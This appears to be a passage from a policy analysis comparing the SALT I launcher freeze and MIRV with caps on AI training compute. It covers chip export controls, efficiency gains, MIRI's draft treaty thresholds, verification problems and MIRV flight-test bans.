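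American developers also have strong reasons to save compute. McGuire says all the American companies call compute their greatest need, and a company that halves the compute for a training run can use the savings to train a better model. No cap forced Anthropic to use as little compute as it did on most of its 2026 models. As with MIRV under the launcher freeze, the chip limits seem to have affected the direction of some of the work on saving compute more than whether it happened.

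### What the shortage cost Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. McGuire reports that Alibaba and other Chinese companies also say they are short of compute. He thinks that without the controls China would have used state subsidies to build some of the largest data centres in the world. McGuire helped design the controls and has an interest in their success, but the companies have little reason to exaggerate a weakness to their investors.

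In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Not all experiments benefit from running in parallel, so Parrack thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might make research about 1.9 times as fast. American models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones.

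That lead of a few months is shorter than one forecast implied. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, projected that by 2027 a developer confined to older, permitted chips would pay about ten times as much to train a model. It also projected that, with efficiency doubling every eight or nine months, such a developer would reach a given capability two to three years after the leaders. The forecast assumed that the controls would be fully effective and that the threshold would stay the same. In practice, Chinese companies bought H800s and H20s, rented American chips and obtained others from smugglers, so the actual lead doesn't show how well a limit that blocked all these routes would have worked.

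The chip shortage probably limits how much AI China can use more than it limits the quality of China's best model. A developer trains a model once, and better methods reduce the computing power required, but serving millions of customers takes chips every day. Parrack notes that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

### Why a limit on chips ages faster

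A cap on the number of chips leaves more room for growth than a cap on operations, because the operations each chip performs and the capability a developer gets from each operation can both still rise. Nvidia's A100 and H100, released about two years apart, show how quickly operations per chip can rise. The last two rows of the table use the chips' rated speeds, which real training runs do not reach.

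| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 312 | 989 |
| Trillion floating-point operations per second at 8 bits | not available | 1,979 |
| Total processing performance | 4,992 | about 15,800 |
| Chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in a year, at 16 bits | about 10,000 | about 3,200 |
| The same, at 8 bits | not available | about 1,600 |

A company with a cap of 10,000 chips could replace its A100s with H100s, much as SALT I allowed the United States to put Minuteman IIIs in existing silos. Its 16-bit operations per second would rise 3.2-fold, equivalent to 1.8-fold a year. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, capability per chip grows 5.3-fold a year. A capability that initially needs ten times the permitted hardware would then be possible under the cap after about 1.4 years, compared with 2.1 years under a cap on operations. A full change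 to 8-bit training would shorten the 1.4 years to about 1.1. Actual growth comes in steps, as companies buy and install new chips. Unlike a cap on operations, a cap on chips also lets a developer run a longer training job.

Under a fixed American limit on performance per chip, the permitted chips fall further behind the best ones each year. Developers restricted to them are at a growing disadvantage in the race, even as better methods let them do more with those chips. American sellers also lose more business over time. The Bureau loosened its policy in January 2026, but holding capability constant would have required tightening it.

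The November 2026 rule avoids part of the problem because a newer chip uses up more of the 12 million TPP. It does not count better training methods, and it does not fully count the gain from shorter numbers, since TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one even when it is almost as useful in training. With 12 million TPP of rented H100s, a Chinese developer could repeat DeepSeek-V3's whole training run in about five months, if the chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did. If training efficiency has tripled every year since V3 came out, training an equally capable model on the same hardware would now take less than three weeks.

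## How far the comparison between launchers and compute holds

SALT I and the American chip rules both limited hardware while each piece of hardware became more useful. The two cases may still call for different policies, so each step of the argument from one to the other needs checking.

Nobody seems to have published the comparison between MIRV and compute caps. Many writers on AI treaties draw on nuclear arms control, and some warn that better methods will undermine a fixed limit. *Beyond the Threshold*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes that point, but its example is DeepSeek. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, mention MIRV only when describing the American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet factory to make sure no SS-20s left it. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* comes closer when it says that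 American technical advances mattered more once treaties limited the number of nuclear weapons, but its examples are stealth aircraft and precision-guided munitions.

### The argument in steps

The argument from SALT I to compute has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The limit counts a proxy for what the parties care about.
2. The parties chose the proxy because they could check it.
3. Capability per unit can grow while the count stays fixed.
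4. The parties have reasons to make it grow.
5. Therefore the limit fails at its purpose unless something also restrains growth per unit.

The conclusion follows without the premise about checking. That premise explains why negotiators don't avoid the problem by counting warheads or measuring AI capability.

### Launchers and operations as proxies

The number of launchers was a close proxy for how many targets a country could strike. Each launcher held one missile, so anyone who knew how many warheads each type of missile carried could calculate total warheads from the launcher counts. Training compute is a looser proxy for a model's capability, because 10²⁶ operations can produce a strong model or a mediocre one.

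Defenders of compute limits prefer to compare compute to fissile material rather than to launchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and proposes treating advanced chips the way governments treat enriched uranium. It argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. A blog post, *If you can't trust then verify*, states the assumption behind such comparisons, that one scarce resource accounts for most of the risk.

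Limits on uranium and plutonium are a more encouraging precedent than limits on launchers, but the reason does not apply to compute. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since acknowledged that 4 can be enough. Better designs greatly increased the force of each bomb, but a state with too little material still could not build one. On current estimates, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a third in three to five months, and nobody has found a minimum below which it cannot fall.

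Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the uranium comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that governments cannot withhold any input to AI the way they can withhold fissile material, since smugglers move chips, rivals learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They also argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually. These objections weaken the launcher comparison less, because SALT I applied to two countries that already had thousands of warheads and whose forces also grew gradually under the freeze.

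### Whether outsiders can check the count

Satellites could count silos partly because the military wanted its missiles to survive an attack, a motive unrelated to arms control. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in the same way, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The military then moved its missiles into hardened silos at remote sites, while the space agencies kept their rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

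Regulators chose compute for a similar reason. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), rules centred on compute persist because they fit once-reliable ways of enforcing export controls. But a foreign rival may be unable to verify a unit that suits an enforcement agency, and developers still report their own training totals.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains why independent checks would be difficult. A large data centre is as visible as a missile field, and its power supply and cooling are hard to hide. But to confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The same information could show a rival how quickly the country can mobilise compute and which sites do national security work. Lamberth and Scharre describe this as a general obstacle to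 arms control, because openness that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses.

Vaynman and Volpe think the obstacle is nearly insurmountable for AI. They place it in a "dead zone" where civilian and military uses look alike and are so entangled that inspectors would see both economic and military secrets. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out, a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so an agreement can permit the reactors and forbid those two steps.

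The dead zone is a bigger problem for rules about what AI is for than for a cap on operations. A cap applies equally to medical and military models, so inspectors do not have to tell them apart, though they still need access to the data centre. In 1972 the negotiators accepted launchers as a crude unit and in return got a count that each side could confirm alone. A compute cap would also use a crude unit, but there is not yet a reliable way to count it.

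### Growth per unit and the reasons for it

Capability per launcher and per unit of compute both clearly grew. The United States had MIRVs in its silos before it signed the freeze, and the compute needed for a given AI capability probably falls by a factor of three to six each year.

The incentives are less alike. The American government signed the limit on launchers and also ordered the MIRVs, and Nixon could have cancelled the programme. Governments would sign a compute cap, but companies would make most of the efficiency gains, and they have commercial reasons to do so with or without a cap. The cap could therefore weaken even if a government sincerely wanted it to hold. To stop that, the government would have to restrict ordinary research at companies and universities, which is much harder than cancelling a weapon.

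### What the premises support

The conclusion is too strong because it assumes that a limit is meant to hold total capability below a fixed level permanently. A limit meant to delay capability can succeed even if it weakens every year. On the earlier estimates, developers under a cap would take 1.3 to 2.1 years to reach a capability that initially needs ten times the permitted compute, about 7 to 15 months longer than if their training compute had also kept growing.

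Even SALT I succeeded by some standards. Krepon (2019), in *SALT I, Fifty Years On*, calls the Interim Agreement "riddled with loopholes" and notes that it failed to prevent MIRVs. He still considers it a historic accomplishment because the two powers limited their nuclear competition for the first time and began a process that ended in comprehensive controls and deep cuts.

But those cuts also depended on political changes that no negotiator could have counted on in 1972. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Seventeen agreements with independent verification were made in the 1990s, and none in the following decade. The study attributes the successes to a rare combination of mutual trust and high mutual vulnerability. If that is right, an imperfect AI agreement might lead to a better one,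 but it might just as easily have no successor.

The conclusion also leaves out the option of lowering the limit as capability per unit rises. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends updating a compute threshold as algorithms improve so that it still covers high-risk development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, evidently because MIRI did not expect a cap on scale to be enough.

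Limiting only capability per unit creates the opposite problem. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes Plan A as a deal between the United States and China to pause progress in AI software while building up huge amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, developers could apply better software to all the accumulated hardware, and capability would rise much faster than it would have without the buildup. This is an example of an overhang, in which progress held back by a limit happens quickly once the limit ends.

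The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion. A fixed limit on a proxy holds total capability down only for a while, unless the parties tighten the limit or slow the growth in capability per unit. The faster capability per unit grows, the sooner the limit stops holding total capability down.

### One invention and many small ones

MIRV was a single invention with a name, a budget and a schedule of flight tests. The two governments could have banned it in one sentence, but they chose to leave it out of the limits on offensive missiles. AI training becomes more efficient through thousands of small changes, many of them secret, which cannot be banned that way. A compute cap is therefore harder to protect from efficiency gains than a launcher limit would have been from MIRV.

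The speed of AI progress makes this worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Arms negotiations are slower than that. SALT II was signed four years and seven months after the Vladivostok meeting. If the compute needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 150-fold over the same period.

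Negotiators can plan for a stream of small gains more easily than for a jump like MIRV, because they can measure the average rate of the gains. The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 suggests that they should not rely too much on that average.

### Warheads and copied models

Negotiators could switch to counting warheads in START I because each warhead was a physical object that needed a factory and scarce materials. A trained model, by contrast, is a file, and one with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who found one copy would not know how many others existed. Daley points out that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

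AI negotiators therefore cannot assume they will be able to count the convenient unit first and the important one later. Because models are easy to copy, there is also reason to have a limit that takes effect before or during training, as a compute cap does. A copied model still needs chips to run, so a limit on chips would restrict how many copies a country could use at once, even if it could not prevent copying.

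### Experiments and growth per unit

The freeze on launchers did not slow the engineers who designed the MIRV bus, because they needed test missiles and money but no extra silos. AI researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use the same chips as training. A cap on all of a developer's chips could therefore slow growth in what the developer gets from each chip, as well as limit the number of chips. If Parrack is roughly right that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, halving the compute would slow research by about 30%.

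This favours a broad compute cap over a launcher limit, but it does little for a cap on each training run. A company limited to 10²⁶ operations per run can still run as many smaller experiments as it can afford, and might run more of them with the chips the cap frees up.

Another difference is that AI models increasingly help with AI research, whereas warheads played no part in designing better missiles. This works against a cap of either kind. Under a cap on individual runs, for example, a developer could use its best permitted model to find ways to train more capable models with the same compute.

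### Stability between rivals and delay

SALT I was meant to make relations between two nuclear powers more stable, so the balance between their forces mattered more than the total. If both sides had tripled their warheads without gaining any ability to destroy the other's missiles in their silos, each could still have retaliated and neither would have had more reason to strike first. MIRV was destabilising mainly because it gave an advantage to whichever side fired first.

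A compute cap aims to delay an ability that its supporters consider dangerous in anyone's hands. If all developers become three times as efficient, the balance between them stays the same, but they are all closer to that ability. Growth that might have been tolerable under a missile agreement therefore defeats the purpose of a compute cap. The danger point is also uncertain. A talk published by FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the sensible course is to brake early. This uncertainty and the gains in efficiency are both reasons to set a cap well below the suspected danger point.

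A rival's willingness to accept a cap also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. The historian Niall Ferguson supports AI arms control between the United States and China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he writes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China needs an agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

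An equal cap on training compute would take away more of the United States' advantage than of China's, because the United States has more compute to give up. The two countries would then compete on methods. Kissinger was confident in 1972 that the United States would stay ahead in such a contest, and an American president might make the same bet. But the Soviet Union took about four years to deploy MIRVs after the United States did, while Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones.

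### What writers on AI arms control recommend

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a split between people who find nuclear analogies helpful and people who consider them a distraction. Daley finds them helpful, with reservations. He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." In his view, arms control experience helps with verification, but the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, so the race may offer no basis for restraint like the parity and mutual vulnerability behind some nuclear agreements.

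Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring of it. He defends monitoring compute for now, because a large run needs so many chips and so much power that it leaves evidence before the model is finished. He does not think this will stay useful indefinitely, because longer reasoning at inference can add abilities without a new training run, and more efficient algorithms could let a run that obeys the rules produce the outcome the threshold was meant to prevent.

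MIRV illustrates this general point, though Daley does not mention MIRV. His design also depends less on the proxy than a cap would, because it would give the two governments warning rather than restraint. They would still learn of the largest runs even if the threshold were outdated.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record under nuclear treaties. They also argue that chip-hours, model files and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access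 without seeking its consent.

Their article also objects more broadly that the American and Chinese policy statements of July 2025 make a "category error". On this view, the statements treat AI as a class of weapons suited to the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control, when it is a general-purpose technology. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's model Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the article, and that they edited it. The objection doesn't fit the two statements well. By the article's own account, the American plan is about winning a technological race and the Chinese plan proposes a new international organisation, and neither sounds like a cap.

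The objection is stronger against an actual compute cap, since so many industries use the same chips. But a technology with many uses can still depend on something countable, as electricity depends on power stations. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy assumes that AI depends on hardware in this way, because export controls work only if access to hardware makes a large difference. Better methods weaken those controls as well as a cap.

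Their strongest argument is about cheating, which is a separate problem from the one MIRV illustrates. The United States multiplied its warheads without breaking the Interim Agreement, and China could likewise obey a compute cap to the letter and still build steadily better models through efficiency gains. Cheating would remain a concern even if those gains stopped tomorrow.

A third view is that an imperfect limit is worth having because it gives people more time. The AI Frontiers essay rejects the nuclear model but accepts that export controls give the country imposing them some time before its rivals catch up, and says the policy question is then how to use that time. Likewise, a year's delay from a cap is worth a good deal if governments and companies use it to make AI systems safer or to prepare for them, but very little if they use it only to find better training methods.

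Supporters of a temporary limit would also have to agree on when it has stopped working. Daley expects that decision to be political, and cites the test ban talks of 1963 as a precedent. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. Daley thinks opponents of a compute threshold could similarly present each possible evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, even when only the threshold needs changing.

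## Lowering or re-weighting the compute limit

Suppose governments have capped training compute, and a year later developers need only half as many operations for the same result. The simplest remedy is to keep counting operations but halve the limit. The limit on N in C = N × q then falls as fast as q rises, so total capability stays where the negotiators wanted it. SALT I had no such provision. Holding the warheads on American missiles at their 1969 total of 1,700 would have required lowering its ceiling from 1,710 launchers to about 400 by 1978.

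### Schedules, expert panels and weights

A treaty could schedule a lower limit for each year. Governments would know all the numbers when they signed, and the limit would keep falling unless they agreed to stop it. But the negotiators would have to guess how fast efficiency would grow years ahead. If they planned for threefold growth a year and it turned out to be sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. A schedule also makes no allowance for jumps like the arrival of the transformer.

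Alternatively, an expert body could revise the limit from time to time. It could respond to jumps, but it would need good evidence, and it would have to persuade any government that could block a change not to do so.

Governments could also leave the limit alone and change how they count. If F is the number of operations in a training run, w is the efficiency of its methods compared with those in use when the treaty was signed, and L is the limit, the rule becomes

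F × w ≤ L

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and every developer gets the same weight, w is gᵗ after t years. The rule then allows F up to L / gᵗ, just as a falling limit would. Weighting differs from lowering the limit only if inspectors give different weights to different runs, so that an operation in an efficient design uses up more of the allowance than one in a wasteful design. This would require them to examine each developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets, and developers would gain by hiding their best ideas.

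The weights would also be very uncertain. An inspector who relied on direct comparisons between models, like those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, would learn the right weight only after someone had trained the more efficient model. Published estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 3-fold to 60-fold, so after two years the weight could be anywhere from 9 to 3,600.

Nobody seems to have proposed a fixed schedule or a full system of weights for AI.

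### Why the MIRI draft chose 10²⁴ and 10²²

MIRI wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people until someone can make it safe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

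The draft weights operations in one small way. It counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, whereas the American export rules count it as half of a 16-bit one. A developer therefore could not double its allowance by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but a developer can only find out what a model can do after training it, which may be too late. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI therefore set the cap below the training compute of models it considered safe, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. MIRI wanted a margin for better methods during the one or two years it expected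 a treaty to take to come into effect, though it still describes the number as a gamble.

The lower threshold follows from the size of the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated 8-bit speed, these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Their owner could easily reach the 10²² level that requires approval but would struggle to reach the 10²⁴ cap. Hobbyists would be unlikely to pass 10²² by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless.

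A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them were free to download. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could try to stop anyone from substantially improving them.

The margin does not last long. Training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency has grown threefold a year since its release, an equally capable model would have fitted under the cap after 13 months, or after eight months if growth was sixfold. MIRI does not regard V3 as dangerous, so the cap has not failed, but it has lost part of its margin.

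Other proposals start much higher. The comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one ban at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

### Who could change the number

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would run the agreement, and an executive council, at first just the United States and China, would supervise it. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. For evidence, the technical body could test models from the monitored runs to see what a given amount of compute now produces. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, or more often if AI advanced too fast for that schedule.

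MIRI says that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. But as efficiency rises, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models to be trained, and a single veto can keep the limit fixed. In the three years between conferences, efficiency would grow 27-fold at the threefold annual rate and 216-fold at the sixfold rate. MIRI notes that the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, have never amended it and have instead adapted it through review conferences. If the treaty set a schedule for tightening the limit, a government that wanted a looser limit would need the other's consent.

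Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" for large training runs and would have an expert panel revise the compute limit regularly. They suggest that the panel use a broad set of capability tests, though they leave open which ones. The panel could adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous record. They would not use the tests as the limit itself, because tests cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Because the tests are imprecise, they also want a substantial safety margin.

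Under this method, the limit changes only after someone has trained the more efficient model, and lowering it then does not get rid of that model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that there is no known way to prove to other countries that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. A panel that met once a year would therefore need a margin of at least three to six times, plus an allowance for sudden jumps in efficiency.

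The EU already has a power of this kind, though it applies to a reporting threshold and not a cap. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the AI Act's threshold when necessary to make it "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts itself after consulting national experts. The European Parliament and the member states can object, but they do not have to pass a new law, so the process is much faster than renegotiating a treaty. Even so, the threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

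### How fast a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall

Suppose a dangerous capability needs just over 10²⁴ operations today, and governments want to keep it out of reach. If efficiency grows threefold a year, they must cut the limit by two thirds every year, and it would reach 10²² after 4.2 years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, they must cut the limit by five sixths every year, and it would reach 10²² after 2.6 years. The table also gives how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit at the speed MIRI assumes.

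| Years after the start | Limit at threefold growth | Days on 16 H100s | Limit at sixfold growth | Days on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 730 | 10²⁴ | 730 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 240 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 120 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.1 |

Once the cap falls to 10²², no permitted runs are left to monitor unless governments have also lowered the monitoring threshold. A forbidden run then takes about a week on a cluster small enough to go undeclared. To keep that time at two years, governments would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100s to one within about 2.5 years if growth is threefold a year, or 19 months if it is sixfold. The MIRI draft mentions a possible cut to eight H100s, which would offset less than eight months of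 progress at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one.

These dates depend heavily on the starting point. If the capability really needs 10²⁷ operations today, governments could keep a cap of 10²⁴ for four to six years before the margin ran out, but they would not know how much margin they had. The dates also assume that efficiency keeps growing at the same rate under the treaty. MIRI hopes to slow that growth by banning some research on algorithms.

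### The floor

A government can enforce a treaty's compute limit only if it can find the computers that could exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask which part of enforcement would fail first as the limit falls.

Inspectors could probably still control chips in declared facilities, because they know where the chips are and can have the power cut off as a last resort. Tracking new chips should also remain possible while so few companies can make them. Finding undeclared chips is the hardest task, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become unworkable first. Small data centres are easier to hide than very large ones because they look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on public evidence, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the pair assume.

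If governments track every new chip, they only need to search for those sold before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think much of the rest can be traced too. But each missing chip matters more as the limit falls, and MIRI itself doubts that governments could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

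Barnett, who works at MIRI, expects governance based on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. A limit that starts at 10²⁴ operations would fall to that level in 3.2 years at threefold annual growth and 1.9 years at sixfold. It would take another 18 or 11 months, respectively, to fall to the level of a gaming card a fifth as fast, if the card had enough memory for the job.

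Long before then, developers might learn to train one model across several small clusters, each legal by itself. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of undeclared clusters or by lowering the permitted cluster size further. Each step would affect a larger number of ordinary owners. MIRI's draft acknowledges that nobody knows whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and says that trying would be morally undesirable.

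Barnett considers continued progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, and he sees no reliable sign that would warn governments before it is too late. He wants them to start tracking chips now, keep chip production concentrated, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These steps would keep a low limit enforceable for longer, but the limit would still have to fall.

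### Following the frontier instead

Some governments may not need to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's reach. Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers with the most compute usually reach new abilities first. A rule could cover those developers, with a compute threshold that changes as needed to keep including them. Officials would learn what the newest models can do and could prepare before the same abilities spread, for instance by having companies repair software that AI can now attack. This approach avoids the floor because officials would not have to watch small computers.

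It suits a reporting threshold like the EU's. The Commission could even raise the threshold as the largest training runs grew, since its purpose would be to single out the leading models. Growth in compute is a reason to raise the threshold, while growth in efficiency is a reason to lower it, and the phrase "state of the art" does not settle which should prevail. Raising it now would be risky, because some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations.

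Following the frontier can replace a cap only if defences keep up. MIRI doubts that they would, because some attacks may be far cheaper than any defence against them. It gives biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have the new AI before anyone had repaired the systems it could break into. If an AI system could escape human control, watching the leading developers helps only if a government can stop a training run before it produces such a system.

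The right number also depends on what the cap is for. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew they were safe. Someone mainly worried about job losses might want to stop all progress beyond the present frontier, since small improvements could eliminate many jobs. That person would need a tighter limit and would have less margin before having to lower it.

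### The politics of a tighter limit

The European record so far suggests that governments may want to raise the limit instead. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the classification. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, though dozens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months.

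Governments have tightened a signed limit before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 scheduled cuts in the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it allowed a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for everyone. It originally aimed to halve production and use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, but by 1992 the parties had agreed that richer countries would stop producing them almost completely by 1996. Chemical companies helped make this possible because they were finding substitutes they could sell at a profit.

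Better methods would similarly reduce the effect of a falling compute limit. A developer whose efficiency tripled while the limit fell by two thirds could still train a model as good as last year's, and could use its spare chips to serve customers. But developers improve at different rates. If one country's developers became only twice as efficient that year, the best model they could legally train from scratch would be worse than before. Under the MIRI draft, that country's government could veto the cut if it sat on the council.

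## Limits at the testing stage, from missile flights to AI experiments

Lowering a compute cap offsets better methods only after developers have found them. A limit could also apply earlier, to the tests that turn an idea into something reliable. The American government could have limited MIRV tests in 1969 and 1970, and its outside advisers recommended doing so.

### Why flight tests were the place to stop MIRV

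An air force will not rely on a missile that has never flown for its deterrent. A MIRV bus has to put each warhead on exactly the right course without help from the ground, and engineers need a series of flights to learn how often it fails and how far its warheads miss. Those flights are hard to hide because the missile travels thousands of kilometres and the re-entry vehicles come down where the other side's radars and ships can observe them.

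In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a subcommittee explained why testing mattered. Each country could observe the other's tests, but neither could verify deployment without inspectors at the silos. Once one country had tested MIRV enough to trust it, the other would have to assume it was being deployed and react. The subcommittee called that stage of testing the "point of no return". It found no firm evidence that either country had reached it, but the Pentagon planned to finish its tests in June 1970.

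A test ban before that point would have left both sides with a design that neither trusted. After that, either side could have installed a working weapon unseen, even if further tests were banned. Confidence in a weapon also matters more to an attacker than to a defender. A first strike on silos fails unless nearly everything works, while a few dozen surviving warheads could devastate an enemy's cities in retaliation. Test limits therefore do most to discourage a first strike, which was the use of MIRV that worried people most.

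Senator Edward Brooke urged Nixon in April 1969 to propose an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests, but Kissinger advised against it. According to Kieninger, American officials assumed that satellites and radar could monitor a moratorium, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on on-site inspections. The two governments did not exchange offers until April 1970. The American offer would have banned testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, but let the United States keep producing and stockpiling what it had already developed. The Soviet offer would have banned production and deployment, without inspections, but let Soviet engineers keep testing and catch up.

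In December 1970, the president's advisory committee under John McCloy again pressed Nixon to seek a ban on MIRV flight tests. In a letter that survives alongside papers by Kissinger and Pickering (1970), the committee told him that the United States could adequately monitor a ban and that Washington had never offered one without on-site inspections. Soviet engineers had only just begun what looked like genuine MIRV tests, and the committee feared that this was the last chance to stop them. Kissinger replied that he doubted Moscow was serious. Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk, agrees that monitoring was feasible and thinks both governments avoided a ban because they wanted freedom of action.

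By the time McCloy wrote, Minuteman IIIs had been on alert for more than three months. A ban would have left the United States with a proven MIRV and the Soviet Union without one, so Soviet agreement was far from certain. An equal bargain had been much easier to imagine in the spring of 1969.

### SALT II's rule for missile types

By 1979 both countries had thoroughly tested their MIRVs, so a test ban could not get rid of them. The negotiators of SALT II instead used past tests to decide how to count missiles. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted towards its MIRV ceiling, whatever it carried. This included the single-warhead versions of the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19.

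The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM by restricting tests. Neither country could test a type with more re-entry vehicles than the treaty listed for it: three for the Minuteman III, four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. A bus can practise releasing a warhead without letting one go, so the negotiators also limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test. They restricted the encryption of telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, wherever this would hinder verification.

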